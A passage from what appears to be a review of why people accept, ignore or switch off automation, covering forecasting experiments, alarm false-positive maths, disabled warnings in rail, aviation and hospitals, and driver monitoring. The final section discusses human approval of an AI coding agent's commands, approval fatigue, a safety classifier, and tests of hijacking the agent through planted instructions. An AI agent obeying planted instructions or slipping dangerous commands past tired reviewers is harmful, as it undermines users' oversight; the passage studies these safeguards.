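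Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, call this mismatch "accountability-authority asymmetry". They interviewed 16 US workers who regularly used AI systems at work: six doctors, five bank employees, and five people in workplaces where a system assigned tasks or made recommendations that staff were expected to follow.

The doctors used systems that flagged abnormalities or suggested diagnoses, and they made the final decision. They mostly wanted help checking the advice, such as a warning that a scan's quality might make it unreliable. The bank employees had less say. An automated system approved or refused loans, and the employees had to tell the customer. One said, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". Two described customers who had gone bankrupt after a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. They thought the system had missed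 this context, but they had few ways to add it or change the outcome.

In the third group, a recruiting director could reject the system's recommendations but said, "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team." The system is formally at level 4 because it suggests one option and a person decides. But only rejecting a suggestion requires an explanation, so the system has more authority than its level implies. A survey that describes a tool only by who may overrule it would miss this requirement.

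Lee and colleagues recommend giving bank employees reasons they can pass on to customers, including what would have to change for an approval, and a way to correct decisions that ignore special circumstances. For systems that assign work, they recommend letting staff inspect and challenge patterns in the assignments over time. An explanation of a single assignment would not tell a café worker why the same colleague always gets the best station.

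The interviews document a grievance but do not establish that it causes people to refuse tools. The bank employees could not refuse, and each kind of system came from a different sector, so some of the differences between systems may be due to differences between medicine and banking. A direct test would describe the same conflict aid to several groups of controllers and vary only who is legally responsible for its mistakes. If responsibility matters, controllers told that the manufacturer or employer is liable should accept a higher level of automation than those told that they are liable themselves.

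### Some control, but not necessarily more

Letting people adjust a tool's output could help with both autonomy and responsibility, because they can correct an error before they have to answer for it. The best-known experiments on this are in Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). Algorithm aversion is their term for people's reluctance to use an algorithm they know is imperfect, even when it outperforms human forecasters.

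In the main experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy. The researchers offered them a statistical model's forecasts and told them these were wrong by 17.5 percentile points on average. Some participants had to choose between using only the model's forecasts and using only their own. Others could adjust each forecast from the model by up to 10 points, or overrule 10 of the 20 completely.

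Dietvorst and colleagues found that 32% of participants chose to use a forecasting model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could make small adjustments and 73% when they could overrule half the forecasts. People who could make adjustments also earned more, because their forecasts were more accurate. Those who could adjust every forecast by up to 10 points changed it by only 4.7 on average, and only 39% of those who could overrule 10 forecasts overruled all 10.

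Part of the preference for adjustable models needs no psychological explanation. An adjustable model is at least as useful as a fixed one, since people can leave its forecasts alone, and anyone who expected to spot a few of its errors had a good reason to want the option. By that reasoning, people should have preferred a larger permitted adjustment to a smaller one, but in a later experiment that varied the size, their choices were relatively insensitive to it. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily more of it.

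The preference also applies to human forecasts. In a supplementary experiment, people were more willing to use forecasts from another participant, who was not an expert, if they could modify them. Some resistance to decision automation may therefore be resistance to letting anyone else make the final decision. Westin and colleagues had also suspected this when they tested for bias.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), 280 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals. People were again more willing to use a model when they could adjust its prediction, here by up to 50 bicycles. Half the participants also saw graphs of how the model used each factor, such as temperature or time of day. The graphs increased use of the model only slightly, and the difference was not significant. They explained the model's reasoning more directly than the detailed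 display in the Swedish simulations did, so this experiment is better evidence that people care less about understanding a tool than about being able to change what it produces.

The right to adjust also had practical value for some participants. Of the 68 who predicted more accurately than the model, 67 had seen its predictions. Seeing them seems to have helped these participants find and correct the model's errors, although most people still did worse than the model alone.

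Giving people control over the earlier stages has had mixed results. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* repeats the finding that people are less averse to an algorithm whose output they can change, but reports that influencing its input had only a limited effect. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) found that changing the input factors did not reduce aversion, while choosing which algorithm to train did. Control over both the process and the outcome worked no better than control over either alone, which also suggests that some control is enough.

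All these tasks were forecasts, with a few dollars or pounds at stake and no time pressure. Adjusting a predicted test rank by a few points is easy. The equivalent for a conflict aid would be changing a proposed 20-degree turn to 25 degrees, and a controller would have only a few seconds to check the new turn against the other traffic. She may like being able to adjust the turn just as much, but doing so would take more effort and could create new conflicts.

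### Which explanations predict a break

The explanations imply different patterns on the ten-level scale. The table assumes that each one operates alone.

| Explanation | Where acceptance should fall | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy and competence | When the tool starts to choose (levels 2 to 4), or when the person loses the last chance to overrule it (level 7) | A break, if people mainly want some control |
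| Weaker sense of agency | From level 2 upwards, as options disappear and the tool begins to start actions | Mostly a gradual decline |
| Disagreement over method | From level 4, where the tool commits itself to one solution, and further once the person cannot reject it | Depends on how often the two disagree |
| Responsibility without control | Between levels 6 and 7, where the person loses the veto but keeps the blame | A break |

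The forecasting experiments fit the idea of a break best. People were much less willing to use the model when they had no control over its forecasts, but once they had some control, the amount made little difference. A tipping point in automation would look similar, with acceptance staying roughly level while people can still intervene and dropping steeply when they no longer can. The medication study in the previous section had much the same pattern. A break where people can no longer intervene would be near level 7, close to where Bekier's respondents seem to have stopped accepting automation and well above the boundary that Rieth described.

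Disagreement over method fits that break less well. A controller can reject a poor suggestion at level 4, but she has to read it first and may have to drop her own plan, so acceptance should fall somewhat at that level, by an amount that depends on the tool and the person. This explanation is also hard to reconcile with Bekier's finding that people who were not controllers had the same tipping point, since they had no established way of solving conflicts for a tool to contradict.

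The responsibility explanation doesn't fit those participants well either, because they would never have to answer for a collision. They may have imagined themselves as controllers, but a simpler explanation is that they wanted to keep some control. Both motives could influence working controllers at the same step, as could the expectation that the tool will make mistakes nobody can catch.

An experiment could distinguish these motives by keeping a conflict aid at level 7 and changing one thing at a time. If controllers mainly fear blame, moving legal liability to the manufacturer should restore acceptance. If they mainly want some control, a right to switch the aid back to level 5 should restore it, even among controllers who never use that right. If they object to the aid's methods, making it solve conflicts the way they do should help more than either of the other changes.

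## How low acceptance leads people to ignore or switch off a tool

An air traffic controller who dislikes a conflict aid can ignore its warnings, override its proposals one by one, or switch it off. If she ignores a warning, she loses the aid's help with one pair of aircraft but can still heed the next warning. Switching the aid off removes every later warning, for her and possibly for the colleague who takes over her workstation. Ignoring the aid or switching it off counts as disuse only if the aid would have helped her.

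### Trust and self-confidence

In 1994 Lee and Moray reported that operators tended to choose manual control when their confidence in themselves exceeded their trust in the automation, and automatic control when the reverse was true. Gao and Lee's model of switching, described earlier, uses the same comparison.

Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, describes dissertation experiments in which operators ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers, any of which they could replace with manual control. When faults occurred, trust changed over several trials rather than all at once. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias accounted for 61 to 87% of the variance in how much they used the controllers. The biases matched operators' general attitudes towards automation, so two operators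 with the same trust in the plant and the same self-confidence could use the controllers differently because one of them disliked automation in general.

Trust predicts people's use of automation much less well when researchers compare one person with another. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) averaged published correlations between people's trust in automation and how much they used it or followed its advice. The average was about 0.15, so trust explained around 2% of the differences between people in this behavior. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) also found a low average.

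The two results are compatible because Lee followed the same operators over time. An operator may use a tool less whenever her trust in it falls, even if she always uses it more than a colleague who trusts it just as much. (Lee's type of model can also use an operator's earlier behavior, which makes a good fit easier.) So a survey of controllers' attitudes is little help in predicting which of them will switch a tool off. A fall in one controller's trust from one month to the next would probably be a better warning.

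Patton also compared people's trust in an aid with their self-confidence. In one experiment, about 150 students matched package barcodes while dispatching trucks as they filled up. An aid signalled when a truck was ready but made two errors in every 15 trucks, and the students chose twice whether to have it. Those who declined it both times had far more self-confidence than trust, and those who took it both times had the smallest gap between the two. In a second experiment, 50 people searched for a hostile ship among harmless ones. The correlation between the gap and use of the aid was 0.27, just short of statistical significance, and some people with high trust and low self-confidence never switched the aid on.

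The first experiment also shows that people don't simply choose whichever they rate higher, the tool or themselves. On average, the students rated their self-confidence about one point above their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale, yet they chose the aid more than half the time. The aid only gave a signal, so a student could keep it and still watch the truck. People can combine information automation with their own judgement, and they have to choose between the two only when the tool takes over the task. The students also gave their ratings after choosing, so some may have adjusted them to fit the choice.

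Self-confidence is a poor guide to who needs help. The students did worse when the task was harder but were about as confident as before. In the ship experiment, the aid raised accuracy from 26% to 43% on average, but people who did badly without it were no more likely than others to switch it on.

People sometimes accept advice from a tool they distrust. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which teachers reviewed incorrect grades. They were more likely to accept a grade that was too harsh if they believed an AI system, rather than a colleague, had given it.

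### After the tool makes a mistake

People can also abandon a tool they were willing to use at first after seeing it fail. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments that tested this. In the first, 361 people acted as university admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done. Before the paid forecasts began, some participants saw 15 of a statistical model's forecasts with the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own, some did both, and some did neither. Each then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus.

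People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than they were. In this experiment, the model's forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78 and the participants' own $1.38. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, and these people were still less likely to choose it than people who had not seen it at work. (In one experiment, this last difference was not significant.)

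Participants' confidence in the model consistently fell after they saw it make errors, but their confidence in a person mostly stayed the same after they saw that person make larger errors. Most participants who were equally confident in both chose the human. The same thing happened when the human forecaster was a stranger, so pride in their own judgement does not fully explain the preference.

The effect was weaker when the model outperformed people by more. The correlation between having seen both sets of forecasts and rejecting the model works out at about 0.38 in the first experiment, but only 0.12 and 0.15 in two experiments on airline passenger numbers, in which people's errors were about twice as large as the model's. Although the tasks differed in other ways too, the pattern suggests that people respond to good performance, but less than they should.

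Participants who had not seen the model's forecasts were more confident in the model than in themselves. Acceptance was therefore high at the start, and the model's mistakes lowered it. The same may have happened in Bekier and Molesworth's experiment, where the tipping point fell after one exercise with automation.

The harsher reaction may come partly from a belief that algorithms don't improve. In seven experiments, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people avoid algorithms that have made mistakes because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms can't learn from mistakes. Telling people about an algorithm's ability to learn reduced the aversion. But the assumption is correct for a tool whose software stays fixed between updates. A controller who sees such a tool mishandle a certain type of conflict can reasonably expect it to make the same mistake next time, whereas a colleague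 might learn from the mistake.

One tool's error may also make people distrust other tools. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four experiments in which people generalised more broadly from an AI system's error than from a comparable human error. The paper attributes this to people seeing AI as inflexible and unable to learn. If controllers react the same way, a poor aid could make them less likely to use a good one introduced later.

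Custom also affects how harshly people judge an algorithm's mistakes. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) asked 1,199 people to judge mistakes made by humans or algorithms. People judged algorithms more harshly when they had read that humans traditionally did the task, and the researchers propose describing the algorithm as the conventional choice to offset this bias. Emotional reactions can differ from these judgments, though. *Why human mistakes hurt more?*, by Qin, Zhou and Zhong, reports an experiment with 250 people in which human errors provoked stronger negative emotions than AI errors did.

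#### When people prefer the algorithm

Other experiments have found the opposite of aversion. Logg and colleagues reported in 2019 that people were more likely to follow the same advice when it came from an algorithm than from a person. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) calls this algorithm appreciation and notes that it can lead to over-reliance. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, found no aversion when people evaluated answers to economic questions. These findings are consistent with the forecasting experiments, in which people also favoured the model until they saw its mistakes.

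*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), a meta-analysis covering 76,142 people, found a mild average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. At that size, if one person rated an AI system and another rated a human, the human would get the better rating about 56% of the time. The aversion was close to zero in the most recent years and smaller in more realistic studies, but stronger in transport and public safety.

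*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) covers 163 studies and concludes that whether people prefer AI or humans depends on the task. People favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they favoured humans by 0.50. The preference for AI was also stronger in what people said than in what they did, so surveys may overestimate how much people will use AI.

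A general dislike of algorithms is too weak and variable to explain much disuse. Errors are a more likely cause, and anyone who uses a tool every day will eventually see some. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people are more willing to use a tool when they can adjust its output, but users can't do this with an alarm that only sounds or stays silent.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even when an alarm is very accurate, most of its alarms can be false if the danger is rare. Suppose that danger is present in one case in 1,000, and that an alarm detects 99% of dangers but also sounds in 2% of safe cases. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are dangerous, and the alarm sounds in 99 of them. It also sounds in 1,998 of the 99,900 safe cases. Only 99 of the 2,097 alarms, or 4.7%, are real.

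In general, if p is the share of cases that are dangerous, h the share of dangers the alarm detects, and f the share of safe cases in which it sounds, then

share of alarms that are real = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

The table applies the formula to the same alarm in places where danger is more or less common.

| How often danger is present | Real alarms per 100,000 cases | False alarms per 100,000 cases | Share of alarms that are real |
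|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,900 | 1,800 | 85% |
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 1,980 | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 1,998 | 4.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.5% |

An alarm can thus do well in trials where dangers are frequent, then annoy its users once in service. Detecting the last 1% of dangers would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. If danger is present in one case in 1,000, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be real.

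Reducing false alarms is difficult because a less sensitive alarm usually misses more dangers. The National Research Council panel noted that designers set the air traffic controllers' conflict alert to miss as little as possible because a missed collision is so serious. In the panel's example, an alarm misses only one danger in 1,000 and sounds in 5.9% of safe cases, yet only about one in 60 of its alarms signals a real danger. The panel suggested telling users in advance that many false alarms are inevitable when danger is rare.

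Alarms can be worth keeping and responding to even when few are real, if checking them is quick. If 4.7% are real, responding is worthwhile as long as the harm prevented by acting on a real alarm is more than about 21 times the burden of responding to any one alarm. Glancing at two aircraft on a radar display takes a few seconds, while a collision could kill hundreds of people.

Fewer of the alarms are useful if the person would usually have noticed the danger anyway. Suppose a controller spots 95% of conflicts unaided, and the alarm detects the ones she misses as reliably as the ones she spots. Then about five of the 2,097 alarms warn her of a danger she would have overlooked. The other 2,092 are nuisance alarms, either false or warnings of conflicts she would have spotted anyway. She may go for months without hearing a useful one and conclude that the alarm is worthless, even though it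 occasionally prevents an accident.

### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, to true alarms after hearing many false ones. Some people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are right, which psychologists call probability matching. Someone who did this with the alarm above, and picked at random which alarms to answer, would respond to fewer than one in 20 real dangers, even though the alarm detects 99% of them.

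Missed dangers and false alarms affect people differently. Patton uses Meyer's distinction between compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance in a narrow sense, which means carrying on with other work while it is silent. False alarms reduce compliance because people learn that the sound means little. After misses, people stop trusting the silence and keep checking for themselves. A controller whose alarm misses conflicts loses time to this checking but will probably still react when it sounds, whereas after many false alarms she may not.

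In an experiment that Patton cites, Dixon and colleagues (2007) found that people whose alarm often missed events looked at the monitored task more while the alarm was silent. False alarms seemed to do broader damage, since they reduced both compliance and reliance. A designer who accepts more false alarms to avoid misses may therefore lose some of the intended protection.

The best-known field study, *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), found no cry-wolf effect among working air traffic controllers. Wickens, Rice and colleagues analysed records of 495 conflict alerts. About 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% between control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they left true alerts unanswered or reacted more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before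 the alert sounded.

These controllers could check every alert against their own view of the traffic, which makes it easier to ignore only the false ones. More than half of the alerts were true, compared with fewer than 5% in the example above. The study is good evidence that experts can cope with a moderate number of false alarms, but it doesn't show how they would react if nearly all alarms were false or if they had no other source of information.

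According to the National Research Council panel, faults in cockpit ground proximity and collision warning systems caused unacceptable numbers of false alarms when the systems were introduced. Pilots at first tended to trust the warnings less than they deserved, and may have ignored genuine ones. Distrust caused by false alarms is harder to overcome than distrust of something merely unfamiliar. Many air traffic controllers, for example, distrusted automatic handoffs but came to accept them once they saw how much work the handoffs saved.

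### Three cases of silenced or overridden warnings

#### Chase, Maryland, 1987

On 4 January 1987, three Conrail locomotives ran past a stop signal near Chase, Maryland, and into the path of an Amtrak passenger train. Sixteen people died. The lead locomotive's cab had a whistle that sounded when signals became more restrictive, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that someone had muffled it with tape.

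The whistle sounded only when the signal had changed, so its warnings were not false alarms in the ordinary sense. But an attentive driver would usually have noticed the change already, so most of the warnings would have been a loud nuisance. Parasuraman and Riley report that investigators found disabled alarms in other cabs too, even after the accident was public knowledge. This suggests a common dislike of the device rather than one careless crew.

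Low acceptance is therefore a plausible reason for the tape, and the crews' annoyance may have been justified. Silencing the whistle was still a bad solution, because its purpose was to alert a driver who had stopped paying attention. The safety board named the engineer's marijuana impairment as the main cause of the collision and also blamed the lack of equipment to stop the locomotives automatically. A working whistle might have alerted the crew in time, but an impaired crew might not have responded.

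#### Guam, 1997

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 hit a hill while approaching Guam's airport at night, and 228 of the 254 people on board died. The controllers' radar system included a minimum safe altitude warning, which alerts the controller if an aircraft is too low for the terrain. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the system, had switched off the warning within 54 nautical miles of the radar to reduce nuisance alarms. The system covered a radius of 55 nautical miles, so the warning was off in about 96% of the area.

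The safety board mainly blamed the captain's poorly executed approach and the other crew members' failure to challenge it, but listed the inhibited warning as a contributing factor. According to a simulation, the warning would have alerted the controller 64 seconds before the crash, early enough to contact the crew.

This was disuse by an organisation. The controller on duty that night had not rejected the warning, and a survey of his attitude would not have predicted its absence. The FAA was responding to a real fault, because the warning constantly sounded for aircraft on a normal approach. But it could have adjusted the warning to the local terrain and approach paths instead of inhibiting it almost everywhere, which removed useful alarms as well as useless ones.

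#### Drug alerts in hospitals

When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the software may warn of an allergy, a dangerous combination or an unsuitable dose. Doctors override most of these alerts. In the systematic review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly and colleagues (2020) found override rates of 46 to 96%. Reviewers had judged 29 to 100% of the overrides appropriate.

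*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji et al., 2018) reports that doctors at one large American hospital overrode about 73% of alerts for allergies, drug interactions and duplicate prescriptions, and classifies about 60% of those overrides as appropriate. These figures imply that out of 100 alerts, doctors accepted about 27, rightly overrode 44 and wrongly overrode 29. Counting every override as disuse would make disuse seem about two and a half times as common as it was.

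The share of overrides that were appropriate depended heavily on the type of alert. It was 98% for duplicate-drug alerts and 96.5% for allergy alerts, which suggests that those alerts were badly designed. It was only 2.2% for alerts that recommended a different drug because of the patient's kidney function. Doctors may have got used to dismissing useless alerts and started dismissing useful ones too, as the cry-wolf effect would predict. But they may also have disagreed with the kidney alerts or been in a hurry, and these figures don't show which explanation is right.

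Unjustified overrides do seem to put patients at risk. In *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit*, Wong and colleagues (2018) examined 2,448 overridden alerts and judged about 82% of the overrides appropriate. Actual or potential harm from a drug followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. The inappropriate overrides made up less than a fifth of the total but preceded more than half of these cases. The study did not assign doctors at random to accept or override alerts, so some of these patients might have come to harm even if the doctor had followed the alert.

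Most overrides were therefore a reasonable response to a poor tool. Pressing doctors to accept more alerts would make many correct prescriptions worse. Removing the duplicate-drug and allergy alerts that doctors rightly dismiss would be safer, and might also make doctors more likely to read the alerts about kidneys.

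## How low acceptance leads to misuse

Misuse usually means relying on a tool too much, and disliking part of a tool can lead to it. Most tools do several things, and people may accept one part and reject another. A controller may want a new display but not its warnings. A driver may want automatic steering but not the camera that checks whether she is watching the road. If she bypasses the camera but keeps using the steering, she relies on a less safe system than the designers intended, out of dislike for the camera rather than trust in the steering.

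### A conflict probe that became a flight list

American controllers used to track each flight on a paper strip. The User Request Evaluation Tool (URET) replaced the strips with a list on a screen and let controllers change a flight's route with a few clicks. Its main purpose was to help controllers plan, by predicting conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead and letting them test a new route for conflicts before giving it to the pilot. MITRE, the research organisation that developed URET with the FAA, installed prototypes at the Indianapolis and Memphis control centres in 1996 and 1997. By early 2004, ten centres had the tool.

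By most measures, controllers accepted URET. *Analysis for Enabling Benefits at User Request Evaluation Tool (URET) Field Sites*, a MITRE report (Walker, 2004), describes staff at the four newest centres as enthusiastic. Three of the four centres were using URET in every sector within five months, whereas the two prototype centres had taken two years. Controllers liked the quick route changes and considered the end of paper strips one of the tool's best features. Yet many did not regularly look at the conflict alerts.

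In *Adaptation and adoption of technologies*, a study for the FAA, Corker, Howard and Mooij (2005) observed 192 controllers at four centres for more than 48 hours. URET raised between 8 and 24 alerts in an average hour, but the controllers checked only eight in the whole period, or roughly one or two in every hundred. The controllers tested a route without prompting from the researchers only 24 times.

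Controllers complained of false alarms, especially in sectors where many aircraft were climbing or descending. False alarms also arose because controllers often turn an aircraft for a few minutes and then send it back to its route. URET had no information about the second turn, so it predicted conflicts on a path the aircraft would never fly. The Delft conflict aid had the same fault. Controllers used more temporary turns in busy traffic, which caused more false alarms and made the alerts least useful when controllers most needed help.

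Responsibility also mattered. One controller described disagreeing with URET about whether a plan was safe and added, "I'm the one that gets the deal". A "deal" is slang for letting two aircraft come too close. Walker adds that the list marked an aircraft as in conflict without naming the other one, and that controllers took pride in knowing their own traffic. According to Westin, Bolic studied URET's adoption and concluded that controllers rejected it in conflict situations because it did not reflect how they managed them.

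Bolic and Hansen (2005), in *Automation adoption and adaptation*, found that controllers often used URET differently from what its designers intended, and that usage varied between teams and between centres. This is misuse only in the wider sense of the word, and even that needs qualifying, because the electronic strips were part of the design. The designers had at first left them out, then partly restored them after hearing from controllers. But nobody had planned for the list of strips to become the main reason to have the tool.

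The list also changed who used URET. URET was meant for a team of two, in which one controller handled the immediate traffic and the other was supposed to plan ahead with the function that controllers ignored. The list, which controllers liked, removed the work of handling strips and so made it easier for one person to run a sector alone. Centres staffed sectors this way more often. A controller working alone had less time for conflicts 12 minutes away, and Corker and colleagues never saw a lone controller use URET to test a route.

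The new way of working led to new errors. Just over half the controllers sorted the list by aircraft identifier, which made a flight easier to find but put flights of the same airline next to each other, where their call signs were easy to confuse. On three occasions an observer saw a controller enter a new instruction into the computer without telling the pilot. The screen made the job look done. Failing to tell the pilot was over-reliance in the standard sense, even though the controllers largely ignored the tool's main function.

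It is less clear that accidents became more likely. In 2002, error reports from the Indianapolis, Memphis, Cleveland and Kansas City centres attributed 46 of 168 losses of separation to URET, nearly half of those 46 because a controller had trouble finding information on the display. But the controllers' union had negotiated limited immunity for errors during the tool's introduction, which gave controllers a reason to name URET as a cause. The total number of errors showed no systematic trend as URET came into use.

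Selective use also had benefits. Controllers issued more direct routes because these had become so easy to enter, and Walker cites an official estimate that this saved 60,000 nautical miles of flying a day across the ten centres. But selective use also meant that controllers lost early warning of conflicts. In an analysis of 37 losses of separation at the prototype centres, URET gave an average of seven minutes' notice when it had reliable data, compared with about two minutes from the older conflict alert.

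Low acceptance may not explain the whole pattern. The FAA required controllers to use the list as their primary source of flight data, but its *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools* told them to consider solutions to an alert and test routes only "when sector priorities permit". Controllers would have used the compulsory list more than the optional conflict functions even if they had liked both equally. Training at the first centres had also neglected the conflict functions, though controllers at the later centres still used them inconsistently despite better training.

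The URET case does not fit well with a tipping point at the start of decision automation. A conflict alert is information automation, at level 1 on the ten-level scale, so controllers should have accepted it easily. Instead, they ignored it and embraced a function that automated part of carrying out their decisions. How well each function suited their work seems to have mattered more than its level of automation.

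### Drivers who want the steering but not the monitoring

Partial driving automation steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Because people find it hard to keep watching when they have little else to do, many cars monitor the driver with a camera or a steering wheel sensor and issue a reminder when the driver seems inattentive. Drivers who want the automation may not want this safeguard.

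Two reports on surveys by AutoPacific, a market research firm, suggest that many drivers don't want to be monitored. According to The Drive's *Hands-Free Driving Aids Top List of Most Wanted New Car Features*, 43% of people who planned to buy a car within three years wanted hands-free driving that still requires the driver's attention. The Autopian's *Study Shows Drivers Want Their Cars To Stop Nagging Them* reports that monitoring for distraction and drowsiness was the least popular driver aid, at 34%. The two percentages come from different questions, so the difference between them does not measure resentment of monitoring.

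Other surveys found much more favorable views. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, surveyed nearly 3,500 owners of Subarus with a camera that watches for distraction and drowsiness (*Subaru owners see value in driver attention system*, 2025). 87% kept it on for most or all of their drives, and 70% wanted it in their next car. The few who had switched it off called the alerts annoying and too frequent. Most owners reported some false alarms, but many of these came when they had looked away to adjust the radio or navigation system, which the camera is meant to detect.

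That camera works independently of automated steering, so owners do not have to accept it to get a feature they want more. A monitor that can shut off the automation might be less popular, though IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* also reports high acceptance of several kinds of driver monitoring. Drivers in that survey overwhelmingly preferred to start automated lane changes themselves, and more of them chose hands-on versions of the technology than hands-free ones. Probably only a minority of drivers resent monitoring, but they can still cause a lot of crashes.

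#### Satisfying the monitor without watching the road

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two month-long studies of driver behavior, conducted with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In one, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla for about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. They triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. Drivers had at least one hand on the wheel for roughly half of these warnings, so many must have felt like nuisance alarms.

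Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate at which they escalated to stronger warnings fell by 64%, because drivers had learned to respond in time. But around the time of the alerts, drivers looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more often than before. Some responded quickly to keep the warnings from escalating while they carried on with something else. The safeguard would have looked successful if the only measure had been how often drivers ignored a reminder.

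This could be because drivers accept the automation and treat its safeguard as an obstacle, or because they trust the car and think the reminders are unnecessary. The study did not separate the two explanations, and with 14 participants a few people can dominate the results. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 times the system locked someone out for the rest of the trip.

The other study gave 29 people a Volvo with partial automation. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the system on than when they drove unassisted. One of the three groups was distracted for more than 30% of the time it used the system, and the other two became more distracted in the second half of the month. Growing trust is the more natural explanation here. IIHS had suggested something similar in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), which said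 some drivers may have been "lulled into a false sense of security".

#### Two fatal crashes

High trust also seems the better explanation for two crashes that the US National Transportation Safety Board covered in March 2026 in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*. Two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, hit stationary vehicles at highway speed, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia. The car in Philadelphia struck two others on an interstate highway, and the drivers of both struck cars died.

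The NTSB concluded that the Philadelphia driver failed to respond because of alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction, probably from a phone. It attributed the distraction to "overreliance on and misuse of" the automation, which treats overreliance and misuse as distinct. In San Antonio, the car's navigation screen probably distracted the driver, and the board again blamed overreliance. According to Collision Repair Mag, the board also found that Ford's monitoring "did not effectively mitigate visual distraction and driver disengagement".

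Both drivers seem to have relied on the car too much, and the monitoring was too weak to stop them. Nothing in these findings suggests that either driver resented it. Weak monitoring gives drivers little to resent, so a lack of complaints isn't evidence that it works.

### Approving without reading

A safeguard can also fail while people use it exactly as instructed. Claude Code, an AI agent sold by Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In its original default mode, it asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. This is level 5 on the ten-level scale, where the tool acts only if the person approves, and it looks like strong human control.

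Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93% and used the term "approval fatigue" for people ceasing to pay attention to what they approve. When the agent presents a plan for a whole task, users reject 39% of the plans.

The contrast suggests that people engage more with a plan, which shapes the next hour of work, than with a request to run one command. The 97% approval rate does not prove that anybody is careless, because an attentive user would approve the same share if 97% of the commands were harmless and useful. And a user who rejects a plan may simply want the work done another way, without having spotted a danger.

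Users have little reason to keep reading permission prompts when nearly every command is safe. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes five seconds to read, a user spends about 83 minutes reading prompts per dangerous command. People learn that the prompts carry little information, as they do with conflict alerts that are nearly always false.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. An automatic classifier, which judges whether a command is safe, assessed the same commands.

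| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Anthropic gives the totals and the two disagreement figures, and the other cells can be found by subtraction. Together, the testers and the classifier stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers caught about 5% of the commands the classifier missed, which is below their average. The two therefore tended to miss the same commands, and a tired human would have been a poor backup for the classifier.

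Testers became less vigilant during the session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue therefore contributed to the poor result, but it can't be the main reason, because more than four-fifths of the testers missed the command even at the start. They may not have recognised the danger, or may have trusted the agent not to propose anything harmful. They also had little reason to worry, since the code was not their own and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Developers working on their own projects might do better.

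Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to support its decision to let the classifier replace most permission prompts by default. This "auto mode" lets the agent work longer without a person, which makes the product more useful to customers. Two outside firms tested the mode in cooperation with Anthropic, but they measured how well it resists attacks, not how well people review commands. In the test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through planted instructions succeeded. This is limited evidence that the mode stops such attacks, because they succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks switched off.

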